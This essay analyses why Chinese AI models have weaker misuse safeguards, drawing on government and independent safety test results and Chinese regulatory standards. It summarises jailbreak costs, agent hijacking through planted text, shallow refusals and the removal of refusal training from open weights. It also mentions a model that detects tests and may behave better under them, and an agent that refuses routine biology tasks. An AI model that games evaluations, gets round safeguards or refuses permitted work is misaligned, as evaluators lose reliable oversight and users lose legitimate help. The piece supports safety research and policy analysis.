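# Why Chinese AI Models Have Weak Misuse Safeguards: Low Safety Investment or Different Priorities

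## The question and the competing explanations

Misuse safeguards are the measures that keep an AI model from helping a user do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. All leading developers build some, but how well they work varies widely. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised the industry with a strong model that anyone could download. Since then, testers have repeatedly found that a series of Chinese models help with dangerous requests more readily than the best-protected American ones. Observers disagree about the reason. Some think the companies spend too little on safety, while others think the companies and the Chinese government spend on a different kind of safety.

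In July 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which had typical results. The Chinese model answered sensitive biological questions far more often than the American models did. It never refused in ten tasks that asked for working exploits of software flaws, although it turned down most requests with an openly malicious purpose. Later that month CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reported in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the safeguards of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Testers inside China find a similar gap. Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, runs a public website that plots the safety of models against their capability,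 and most open Chinese models score lower on safety than closed American ones. The gap is also changing. In October 2026 Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported new curbs on cyber offence in Kimi.

Eight developers account for most of the evidence. Four are established internet companies:

- Alibaba, China's largest cloud provider, makes the Qwen models.
- ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, makes Doubao.
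- Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat, makes Hunyuan.
- Baidu, the search company, makes Ernie.

The other four are younger and live mainly from AI:

- DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer.
- Moonshot AI makes Kimi.
- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University in 2019 and makes the GLM series.
- MiniMax is a Shanghai start-up that makes models under its own name.

### Safeguards in the model and around it

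Developers can put safeguards in the model itself or in the service around it. To build a model-level safeguard, the developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, or removes hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Service-level safeguards, which CAISI calls "system-level", run on the computers of whoever hosts the model. They include filters that screen questions and answers, monitors that watch for suspicious patterns, and bans on abusive accounts.

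Some Chinese chatbots use a separate monitor to block answers that the model itself would give. In Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, the American podcaster Nathan Labenz, who spent two weeks in China in July 2026, describes apps that began to answer a sensitive question, then deleted the text and apologised. DeepSeek relies on the same arrangement against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer what it would otherwise refuse. According to China Media Project, DeepSeek's technical papers report a jailbreak rate for its model up to three times that of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI, and the company says that a "risk control system" resolves the problem.

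Such a system applies only to people and software that use the model through DeepSeek. Most leading Chinese developers also release open weights, meaning they publish the numbers a model learned in training, so that anyone with enough computing power can run and alter it. The published weights include safeguards trained into the model, but not those built into the developer's service. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that people with access to the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. The remaining obstacle is hardware, since the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of it to run at full capacity.

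This affects how to interpret a compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers in full. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers with no added filters, while the American models in the same safeguard tests had their filters switched on. The result is a fair measure of what someone who downloads the model can do with it, but a poor measure of how much effort Z.ai puts into safety, because CAISI did not test Z.ai's own hosted service.

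### Low investment and different priorities

"Low investment" here means that a company devotes little money, staff, computing power and time to preventing misuse. "Different priorities" means that it makes a real effort on safety but focuses on other harms, such as forbidden political speech, fraud or content unfit for children.

The two are easily confused because the effort a company makes against misuse is the product of two quantities:

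effort against misuse = total effort on safety × share of that effort aimed at misuse

Suppose one company has a hundred safety staff, of whom five work on weapons and hacking and the rest on political content and scams. A second company has only five safety staff, all working on weapons and hacking. The two might well get the same score on tests of whether their models refuse weapons requests. Both invest little in preventing this kind of misuse, but the first does so because it prioritizes other risks, and the second because its whole safety team is small.

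Both explanations can be true, and often will be, because a company spends little on what it considers a low priority. Counting its misuse researchers is therefore not enough to tell the explanations apart. That also requires looking at what else the company guards against and how its misuse safeguards change as it gets richer.

### Scarce resources at a fast follower

A fast follower is a firm that reaches the technical frontier shortly after the leaders, usually with fewer resources. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, estimates that Chinese firms' training budgets are under a tenth of those of the top American companies and that their models are six to nine months behind (quoted in Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, 2026). For a company in that position, having engineers attack its own model to find weak spots takes them away from the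 work of catching up. Strong safeguards also take a long time to build. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the American nonprofit FAR.AI attributes the most robust ones it tested to more than a year of steady investment. The follower therefore trains its model to make some basic refusals and then releases it.

Being behind the leaders can also make a developer less worried about releasing a model, for reasons unrelated to money. By the time a follower reaches a given level of capability, the leaders have had models of that level in public use for months. If no disaster has resulted, the follower may conclude that one more such model adds little danger. Labenz attributes this thinking to some Chinese start-ups and likens it to Meta's when it released its Llama models. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Graham Webster of Stanford (2026) reports a related argument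 from Chinese experts, who expect the Americans to run into any extraordinary danger first, which would give Chinese officials time to react.

A shortage of money and the comfort of trailing the leading developers result in the same weak safeguards today, but they should end at different times. New capital relieves the shortage, while the comfort lasts until the trailing developer has nearly caught up.

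### Open release

The next explanation is that publishing a model's weights makes safeguards less valuable to the company that pays for them. Kotasthane and colleagues find five motives for publishing: training is cheap, open models bring China prestige, free models undercut what American firms charge for, state-backed capital can absorb the cost, and wide adoption sells Chinese cloud services and hardware. Once the weights are public, users can run the model without the filters on the company's servers, and a determined user can strip out the trained refusals. A rational firm would therefore focus on safeguards for its own hosted service, which its customers use and its regulator oversees, and do only a modest amount to the weights.

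Open release explains missing filters well, but it explains weak refusals less well. A trained refusal still stops a casual user who downloads a model and runs it without modifying it, and CAISI tested GLM-5.2 unmodified. Explaining why the model answered so many of the biological questions therefore also requires the argument about incentives.

Analysts also disagree about whether open release is a separate cause of weak safeguards. Webster notes that limited access to chips makes it hard for a Chinese start-up to serve its users while it trains the next model. If that is why start-ups let others host their models, open release is partly a result of scarcity. Kotasthane and colleagues reject scarce computing power as the main reason for open release, because Alibaba has more computing power than any other Chinese firm and is the most prolific publisher of weights. Alibaba did withhold the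 strongest Qwen 3.6 model, which Webster attributes to its interest in selling cloud services, but it resumed publishing its top models with Qwen 3.8. Alibaba's case shows that a firm can choose open release without being short of chips, but it is weak evidence about Moonshot or Z.ai, which have no cloud business of that size.

### Rules about content

Content control is regulation of what a service may say, especially about politics, social stability and unlawful material. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of public AI services in China and reviews them before approval. A committee called TC260 writes the security standards for generative AI, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank, tests models and coordinates company pledges.

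In this explanation, companies hire people and build filters for whatever the CAC's review covers, because they cannot offer a service to the public without passing it. According to Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26*, the Communist Party's definitions of "safety" make up a substantial part of the CAC's tests. AI Safety in China reported in 2025 that the first national standards on AI security dealt with current harms and did not address emerging frontier risks. The regulator gives less attention to whether models help users with weapons or hacking, so companies do too.

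Deference to the government strengthens the effect. Labenz's best guess is that Chinese companies see safety standards as the government's job and would feel they were overstepping if they wrote their own. That would explain why so few of them have a safety framework, which is a published policy on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) were more critical, calling complete reliance on government guidance "complete passivity".

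If this explanation is right, Chinese models should get better at refusing weapons requests some time after the authorities start to ask for such refusals. The authorities may have already started, since CAICT added misuse in dangerous domains to its safety benchmark in February 2026, according to AI Safety in China.

### A different view of catastrophe

The fourth explanation is that Chinese officials and developers consider catastrophic risk real but remote, or believe that they could contain it. Catastrophic risk means the risk of mass harm, for example through AI-aided biological weapons or cyberattacks, or through loss of human control over AI. Officials and developers rank this risk below growth and below harms that they already see, and they set rules and budgets accordingly. From outside, this explanation and the content-control explanation can be hard to tell apart, but this one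 depends on what officials believe about catastrophic risk. Under the content-control explanation, a regulator preoccupied with political speech could neglect weapons even if all its officials worried about them.

AI Safety in China reports that one large state-affiliated think tank acknowledged loss of control as a risk but gave it medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely soon. Loss of control concerns runaway systems more than malicious users. On misuse, the argument Labenz heard most was that nobody runs a model with trillions of parameters on a laptop, so the business that hosts it is what matters. He also got the impression that officials believe they could force a dangerous open model off Chinese servers after its release. He points out that no other government has that power over its own internet, and a model removed in China would still be available in other countries.

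Senior managers at one large Chinese technology company, however, insisted to him that they care about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They were talking to a visiting American with an interest in AI safety, so what they said deserves less weight than the company's testing and staffing.

### A few strict Americans

China may not be unusual, although all four explanations start from the assumption that it is. FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four models and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. It found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost over $14,000. A universal jailbreak for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. For xAI's Grok 4.5, an attack that worked in every field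 tested cost $58.

FAR.AI's ranking included no Chinese model. Labenz, drawing on the views of FAR.AI's chief executive and on Concordia's data, places Chinese models somewhat below Gemini and Grok. He thinks the American lead would be slim without OpenAI and Anthropic. (Anthropic sponsors his podcast.) The Future of Life Institute grades companies on their overall safety practices, not just their safeguards. It gave an F to xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, and a D- to Z.ai and Alibaba.

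Google is not short of money, and neither Google nor xAI answers to Chinese censors, so weak safeguards can evidently arise without a shortage of money or censorship. Both may still contribute in China, but on this reading the main question is why two San Francisco companies went so much further on safeguards than everyone else.

### What each explanation predicts

| Evidence | Scarce resources | Open release | Content control | View of catastrophic risk | A few strict Americans |
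|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of models | Rich firms do better than start-ups | Hosted services refuse far more than downloaded weights; closed Chinese models do better than open ones | Strict political refusals beside lax weapons refusals, at rich and poor firms alike | Firm refusals for familiar harms such as fraud, lax ones for mass harm | Most non-Chinese models score close to Chinese ones |
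| Legal texts | Little bearing; firms may fall short of rules that do exist | Duties fall on services and leave published weights alone | Detailed tests for political and unlawful content, little on weapons | Catastrophic risk appears as a distant concern without firm duties | The strict companies go well beyond what American law demands |
| Release decisions | Quick launches after short safety tests | Firms publish weights despite known weaknesses and hold back for commercial reasons | Delays come from content review | No delays for safety until an incident or a striking new capability | Few firms outside the strict ones hold back a model for safety |
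| Staffing and money | Small safety teams that grow with revenue | Spending on the firm's own service, little on the weights | Large content teams beside small misuse teams | Small misuse teams even at rich firms | Two companies far outspend rich American rivals as well |
| Publications | Safety results rare, above all from start-ups | Warnings to those who deploy the model, little work on refusals that survive tampering | Safety results in the regulator's categories | Much on reliability, little on weapons | Thin safety reports and frameworks from laggards in every country |
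| Statements | Complaints about chips, staff and time | Praise of openness; responsibility lies with the deployer | Developers defer to the regulator | Officials and scientists call mass harm unlikely or containable | Leaders of lax firms anywhere play the danger down |

Some of these predictions distinguish between the explanations better than others. Strict refusals on political topics and lax ones on weapons would fit the content-control explanation, but they would fit a relaxed view of catastrophic risk nearly as well. Comparing a closed Chinese model with its open counterparts is more informative. If the closed model refuses no more than they do, open release becomes a much weaker explanation.

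Changes over time may be the best test of these explanations, and two happened in 2026. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek raised 50 billion yuan, so its safeguards should soon improve if they were weak for lack of money. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August Z.ai held back the weights of its new model GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. A company that had felt less need for safeguards while it trailed its rivals would do this as it caught up, but so would one that had simply changed its mind about the danger.

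## Tests of misuse: what Chinese models refuse and what they help with

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Its testers wrapped openly malicious requests in a common jailbreak and counted how many the models answered. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the announcement from CAISI's parent agency, NIST, reports that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of these requests and the American models answered 8%. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that, with public jailbreaks, DeepSeek's models gave detailed answers on phishing, malware and other restricted subjects in 95 to 100% of tests, compared with 5 to 12% for the American models.

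DeepSeek has since released newer models, so these figures are out of date. They also come from an agency with a stake in the result, since part of CAISI's job is to secure American leadership in AI. The announcement quotes the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, on the dangers of relying on foreign AI. But a gap of 86 percentage points is too wide to attribute to the tester's bias.

The comparison suggests that open-weight models don't have to have refusals as weak as DeepSeek's were in 2025. The American group included gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI had published. If gpt-oss had complied as often as DeepSeek's model, it alone would have pushed the average of the four American models above 20%, higher than the average CAISI reported. So unless CAISI left gpt-oss out of the average, the refusals OpenAI trained into it held up against a common jailbreak.

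### GLM-5.2

CAISI's assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from July 2026, is more detailed, and the results vary a great deal with the kind of request.

The first test used 30 requests for help with hacking, such as planning an attack, writing malicious code, sabotaging a system or evading its defences. CAISI gave every request a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose because attackers and defenders do much of the same work, so a neutral request would have been ambiguous. The testers made each request directly, then repeated it using whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on the model being tested. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests with or without the jailbreak. The best jailbreak also tended to make its answers less detailed, and so often less useful to an attacker.

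The second test had no openly malicious framing. CAISI gave the model ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public set of problems based on real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. In each task, the model works as an agent that receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. CAISI counted how many messages the model completed, up to 300, before it or a filter stopped the work, and GLM-5.2 never refused.

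Ten tasks are a small sample. A model that randomly refused a quarter of such tasks would still refuse none of the ten about 6% of the time. The result therefore rules out frequent refusals but not occasional ones, and it covers only one piece of software. Still, the two tests together show that GLM-5.2 reacts to the intent a user states, so an attacker who doesn't mention a harmful purpose gets the same help as a security researcher.

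Whether that counts as a failure depends on who should have access to such help. Defenders write exploits to prove that a flaw is serious, and a model that refused all such work couldn't help them do this. A developer can limit the help to verified professionals, but only through a service that knows who its users are.

The gap with American models was clearer in biology. CAISI asked the models a private set of sensitive biology questions and scored how often they answered and how much relevant detail they gave. GLM-5.2 answered much more often than the American models and in more detail, but less often than the other Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the scores measure willingness to help and are only weak evidence of how much an attacker would gain.

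CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which text planted in an email or document makes an AI agent act against its user. None of 31 public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. When an automated system kept refining the attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open models but not as long as the closed American ones. Developers have a commercial reason to prevent hijacking because it harms the customer who runs the agent, while answers to dangerous biological questions harm other people.

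Z.ai can evidently train a model to resist manipulation, so its weaker record in biology seems to reflect where it directed its work more than a general lack of means. DeepSeek, by contrast, was weak against both hijacking and misuse in 2025. According to NIST, agents built on its most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow planted instructions than agents built on leading American models. Weakness in both areas is what one would expect from a company that was spending little on safety of any kind.

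### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the model. They tested K3 on ExploitBench and on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either test.

Kimi K3 was also better at cyberattacks than GLM-5.2, which makes the missing refusals matter more. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, and on average reached step 17 of the simulated network attack, compared with step 11. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once somebody directs it and gives it a way in. However, the simulation had no active defenders, and its designers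 had left a path for the attacker to find. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps and ran code of their choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, in about 20 of 41 ExploitBench tasks, while Kimi K3 never did.

The assessment is thin evidence about safeguards. It contains no refusal rate, and it cannot show whether American models would have refused the same work, because the testers had switched off the American companies' service-level safeguards to measure what the models could do. The testers also ran only some of their cyber tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted. They do not describe the hosting, and an ordinary Moonshot customer may have met more resistance. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared the model on Moonshot's own service, where the provider's filter was active, to the same model on another company's servers, where no such filter ran. Moonshot therefore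 did have a service-level safeguard, but anyone could avoid it by choosing a different host.

### Filters on one side only

CAISI's safeguard tests of GLM-5.2 compared Chinese models without filters to American models with them. Suppose that a model refuses a certain share of harmful requests by itself, and that a filter on the developer's service stops a further share. The gap that CAISI measured then has two parts:

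measured gap = (American trained refusals − Chinese trained refusals) + extra refusals from American filters

The part in brackets depends on how each company trained its model. The last term would remain even if both companies had trained their models to refuse exactly the same requests. The formula does not include filters that a Chinese company runs on its own service, so the measured gap is also larger than the difference paying customers of the two companies would experience. CAISI warns that tests of Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own services might produce different results, especially on safeguards.

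The filters account for more of the gap in some fields than in others, and in exploit development they may account for most of it. CAISI measured capability with the American models' service-level safeguards off and their trained refusals still active. On ExploitBench, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 57%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 41% and Claude Opus 4.8 38%, while GLM-5.2 scored 21%. Models that routinely refused to write exploits could not have scored like that. The American models' trained refusals therefore also allow this work, and any protection in the public versions must come largely from the filters. On exploit development, then, GLM-5.2 mainly lacks service-level filters, which nobody can build into downloadable weights.

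Filters account for many refusals in biology too. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* separates refusals by the model from blocks by the provider. In one set-up, an agent running on GPT-5.5 had to judge whether biology tasks were acceptable, and 60% of the routine ones ended in a refusal. The provider's filter blocked 40% of these tasks before the model could decide, and the model refused another 20%. Because the tasks were routine, the figures measure excessive caution more than protection, but they show that the model may account for only a small part of a service's strictness.

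OpenAI's own pre-release testing provides an even closer parallel to the Chinese case. SecureBio, an American biosecurity organisation, tested versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with and without the service's biological filters before the model's release in November 2026. In one test, it asked for help evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early version with the filters off rarely refused these requests, while every version with full safeguards refused them all. If OpenAI had published the weights of that early version, anyone who tested them the way CAISI tests Chinese models would have concluded that OpenAI was careless.

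The best evidence about filters on Chinese models comes from Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). DeepSeek commissioned the work and agreed the fee in advance, but had no say over the tests or findings. Concordia AI tested the model with and without additional guardrails. Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's responses cut its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the field. Guardrails raised its resistance to attack by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. The model broke safety rules much more often without guardrails, but with them it was at least as safe as comparable open models.

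The open-release explanation predicts this pattern. The result also means that testing DeepSeek's weights alone leaves out much of the protection that a guarded service can offer. But it doesn't rule out underinvestment. DeepSeek publishes its weights knowing that many people will run them without guardrails, and the model's own refusals became about half as effective under attack.

CAISI's results are more useful for comparing Chinese developers with each other. GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 all ran on downloaded weights without added filters, so filters cannot explain why GLM-5.2 answered fewer of the sensitive biological questions than the other two. All three companies publish their weights and work under the same national rules. Z.ai apparently trained GLM-5.2 to refuse more of these questions, and publishing the weights did not prevent this.

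### Tests by Chinese evaluators

In July 2025, before CAISI's DeepSeek report, the Chinese government think tank CAICT released safety tests of 15 open coding models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) lists nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four GLM models from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. CAICT graded one model as a "controllable" risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high.

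In the full results, published in November 2025, people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, AI Safety in China reports, and 9.5% of the outputs could have done real harm without changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used more advanced prompt attacks, and they resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious ends. In separate tests, CAICT found that one Chinese reasoning model, which it did not name, had a 200% increase in its rate of harmful output when testers tried to make it misbehave.

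CAICT was measuring cyber misuse a year before CAISI tested GLM-5.2, and it found much the same weakness. This makes the American results harder to dismiss as propaganda. It also counts against the idea that the Chinese state was looking only at content. But CAICT's November report did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. CAICT observed in the report that foreign tests focus on frontier risks and malicious intent, while Chinese tests mainly check whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values.

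Most of CAICT's published results are anonymous, so they don't show whether Alibaba did better than Z.ai, which has far less money. Anonymity also spares the companies embarrassment. According to ChinAI, CAICT invited companies to register their models for tests in June and July 2026, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results. Companies that expect to do badly can presumably choose not to register.

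Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform names the developers whose models it tests. It covers 15 leading developers in China and elsewhere, and looks at cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control. In each area, it runs benchmarks for what a model can do and how safely it behaves, then combines the scores into a Risk Index. A capable model with poor safeguards gets a high index, and a model can get a low one by being either well guarded or not very capable.

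The platform's first results cover the third quarter of 2025. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* describes biological safeguards as inadequate in most models, wherever they came from. Only 15% of the models refused more than 80% of one set of harmful biological questions, and 35% refused fewer than 20%. The models did somewhat better in chemistry, where 30% refused more than 80% of the harmful questions. Concordia AI also tried 31 jailbreak methods. On a scale where higher scores mean stronger safeguards, 40% of the models scored above 80 and 20% scored below 60.

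In these early results, open and closed models had similar safety scores overall, and open models scored notably lower only in biology. If publishing the weights were the main reason for Chinese models' weak refusals, we would expect a wider gap across all areas. However, the comparison combines models from different countries, and open American models may have raised the average for open models.

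The biological Risk Index of Tencent's Hunyuan models rose steeply during the year. The indices of DeepSeek and MiniMax, both much smaller companies, rose early and then fell in cyber offence, biology and chemistry. Alibaba's Qwen followed the same pattern. A rising index can mean that a model has become more capable, but it also means that safeguards did not keep up, and Tencent could have afforded better ones.

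Refusals have been improving in 2026. In May, Concordia AI stated in the title of its first-quarter report, as listed by AI Safety in China, that misuse safeguards were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. It launched a second version of the platform on 19 July, and in August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. Both reports can be true, because a model that refuses more often can still be riskier than its predecessor if it has also become much better at the tasks it should refuse.

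DeepSeek shows the same improvement. Concordia AI found V4 Pro 0813 substantially safer than the April 2026 version, and its dangerous capabilities were still below those of the best open models. The testers caution that the model often detected that it was being tested on some common benchmarks, and that any model that detects a test may behave better than it would in use.

### Models from other companies

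The American models in CAISI's safeguard comparisons all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, with none from Google, xAI or Meta. In 2025 they were three OpenAI models and one from Anthropic, and in the GLM-5.2 assessment they were GPT-5.5 and three versions of Claude Opus. Headlines about a gap between China and America are therefore based on comparing Chinese developers with the two American companies that have the strictest safeguards.

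Other testers have found large differences among models made outside China. A 2025 study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear requests found that rates of harmful answers ranged from 2% for a Claude model, made by the American company Anthropic, to 96% for a model from the French company Mistral. That 94-point gap is larger than the 86-point gap between DeepSeek and the American models in CAISI's test that year.

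SecureBio's BioTIER, a set of 542 questions, provides more recent figures for biology. Some of the questions are dangerous enough that a model should refuse to answer them for general users, and the rest are harmless or borderline. *BioTIER* (2026) tested 52 leading models and found that the share of dangerous questions they refused varied by more than 90 percentage points. A handful of models refused almost all of them, and most gave real answers to at least some.

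SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), which includes repeated runs from autumn 2026, gives refusal rates for named models across part of that range. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 99% of the dangerous questions. xAI's Grok 4.7 refused 88.5% in early October and about 80% a month later. The rate for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 46% when SecureBio first tested it to 74% later, almost entirely because Google had begun to block requests before they reached the model.

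SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro answered harmless questions as readily after Google's improvement as before it. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was stricter. It answered only 37% of the harmless and borderline questions at the end of October, and 57% a week later, after a change to its filters. Grok 4.7 answered nearly all of them. A company in any country that is competing for users might well decide from Anthropic's figures that such strictness would drive too many of them away.

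Models differ as much in how well they resist jailbreaks as in what they refuse outright. In the tests behind FAR.AI's leaderboard, the lowest price for a jailbreak was $24, for Grok 4.5 in the cyber field, and FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against Grok and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that every weakness found belongs to a known class of attack, and that other companies already use defences against these attacks in their products. On that view, neither Google nor xAI had run into a technical limit.

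Google has since narrowed the gap but not closed it. Gray Swan, an American security start-up, measures how often a single jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives success rates of 5.7% for chemistry and 6.2% for biology against Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026. The rates for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released the same week, are 1.4% and 2.9%. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran that month with 24 models, the easiest to break was Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, from the American chipmaker Nvidia, at 11.4% of attempts, so any Chinese model in the contest was harder to break. The hardest was an OpenAI model, at 0.3%.

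These comparisons support the view that Anthropic and OpenAI are the unusual cases. In the early Concordia AI results, only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 against jailbreaks, which leaves Google and xAI in the same broad group as the Chinese developers. But the comparisons don't establish how Chinese models compare with Gemini and Grok, because few of the tests ran either of those and the leading Chinese models against the same attacks with the same filters.

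### Shallow refusals

By late 2026, some Chinese models readily refused harmful requests, but their refusals were not robust. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that Moonshot's newer model almost always refuses direct requests for help with an attack, but its refusals are easy to undo.

The two tests measured different things, so their different results may not mean that Moonshot changed its approach in the four months between them. UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 exploit and network tasks to carry out, and it went along with them, while the later test used direct requests for harmful help. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but still wrote exploits, and Kimi K3 might have done the same.

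Direct refusals cost little to add, and SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra suggests how quickly a developer can add them once it knows they are missing. SecureBio delivered its first findings to OpenAI on 30 October 2026 and received updated versions on 6 November. The version that OpenAI supplied in response refused every request in the test that the early one had rarely refused. OpenAI has more staff and computing power than Moonshot, but any company that can train a leading model should be able to make a similar correction. If a Chinese model fails to refuse plainly dangerous requests, it is therefore more likely that its developer did not test for the problem or did not think it important than that it lacked the money to fix it.

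The strongest safeguards that FAR.AI tested have several layers, with trained refusals inside filters and monitors. To make such a system robust, a developer has to keep attacking it, study what gets through and fix it without blocking too many legitimate users. A fast follower's shortage of people and computing power could plausibly explain why its safeguards are weaker. A developer with a small safety team would start with the safeguards that need the least staff and computing power, and the result would look much like Kimi K3.1 Pro.

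A well-funded developer might stop at the same point if it planned to publish the weights, because users can remove trained refusals even if they resist jailbreaks well. This is why CAISI treats its results for open models as a lower bound on how easy they are to misuse.

Chinese developers don't all make their safeguards equally strong, which makes open release a less convincing explanation for the weak ones. Public jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, in both biology and hacking, although Z.ai was about to release the model's weights. Z.ai had worked on making the model somewhat robust, knowing that a skilled user could remove the protection. Grok 4.7 refused most of SecureBio's dangerous questions, but FAR.AI had broken the earlier Grok 4.5's safeguards for very little money. xAI's safeguards were shallow too, even though it could have run any filters it liked on its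 own service.

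## What Chinese rules require, and how models handle politics

A company that wants to open a chatbot to the Chinese public must first assess its safety and file it with the CAC. The main regulation is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the CAC and six other government bodies issued in July 2023. According to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, Article 17 of the Measures calls for the safety assessment, and TC260 later defined what it involves.

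The first version was a technical document, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). In 2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued a national standard with the same title, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November that year.

Of these texts, only the Measures are strictly binding. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, written about a draft of the first version, describes TC260's requirements as supporting documents for the Measures. A catalogue entry classes *GB/T 45654-2025* as a recommended standard. But a company can hardly ignore the standard, because it supports the CAC's filing process, which the company has to get through to launch.

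Under TC260's 2024 document, the company or an outside assessor it hires checks the service against each requirement and records the result. If the company has used a different method, it must prove that the method works equally well. At least three responsible people sign the report, including the company's legal representative and the head of the safety assessment. A company can report that it only partly meets the requirements, but TC260 does not say what the CAC does in that case.

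Alibaba's cloud business, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped draft the 2025 standard, and Z.ai helped draft the 2024 document. Chinese companies may well see safety standards as the government's job, as Labenz believes, but some of them have a say in what the government requires.

### The 31 listed risks

Both texts are based on the same list of 31 safety risks in five groups. They suggest how many keywords and test questions a company should prepare for each risk.

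| Group | Listed risks | Examples | Minimum keywords per risk | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion of state power, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false information | 200 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender or occupation | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringement of intellectual property, disclosure of trade secrets | None | 20 |
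| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to physical or mental health | None | 20 |
| Unfitness for sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or unhelpful answers in medicine or finance | None | 20 |

The first two groups, which contain 17 of the 31 risks, concern political or social content. Three of these are about the state itself: subversion, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism. None of the 31 explicitly covers weapons or cyberattacks, and terrorism is listed only as something a model might promote.

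The list draws on earlier rules for online content, which name 11 illegal and 9 unhealthy types and are the source of TC260's central term, "illegal and unhealthy information". Such rules deal with what a text expresses. Instructions for making a nerve agent need not praise terrorism, insult anyone or infringe a copyright. They are dangerous because of what a reader can do with them, and a list of forbidden content has no obvious category for that danger.

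A company could still cover weapons under two of the listed risks: harm to someone's physical health, and any other content that Chinese laws prohibit. But the list doesn't require companies to write any test questions about pathogens or malware.

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". In translating TC260's document, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) mostly chose "safety", because the document deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems and less with deliberate abuse. In its introduction to a related draft standard on training data, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, CSET notes that the definition of safety covers both people's physical safety and the censorship of criticism of Communist Party rule.

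### What it takes to pass

The 2025 standard sets out four main tools for testing a model's answers:

- A library of at least 10,000 keywords, which the company updates every week.
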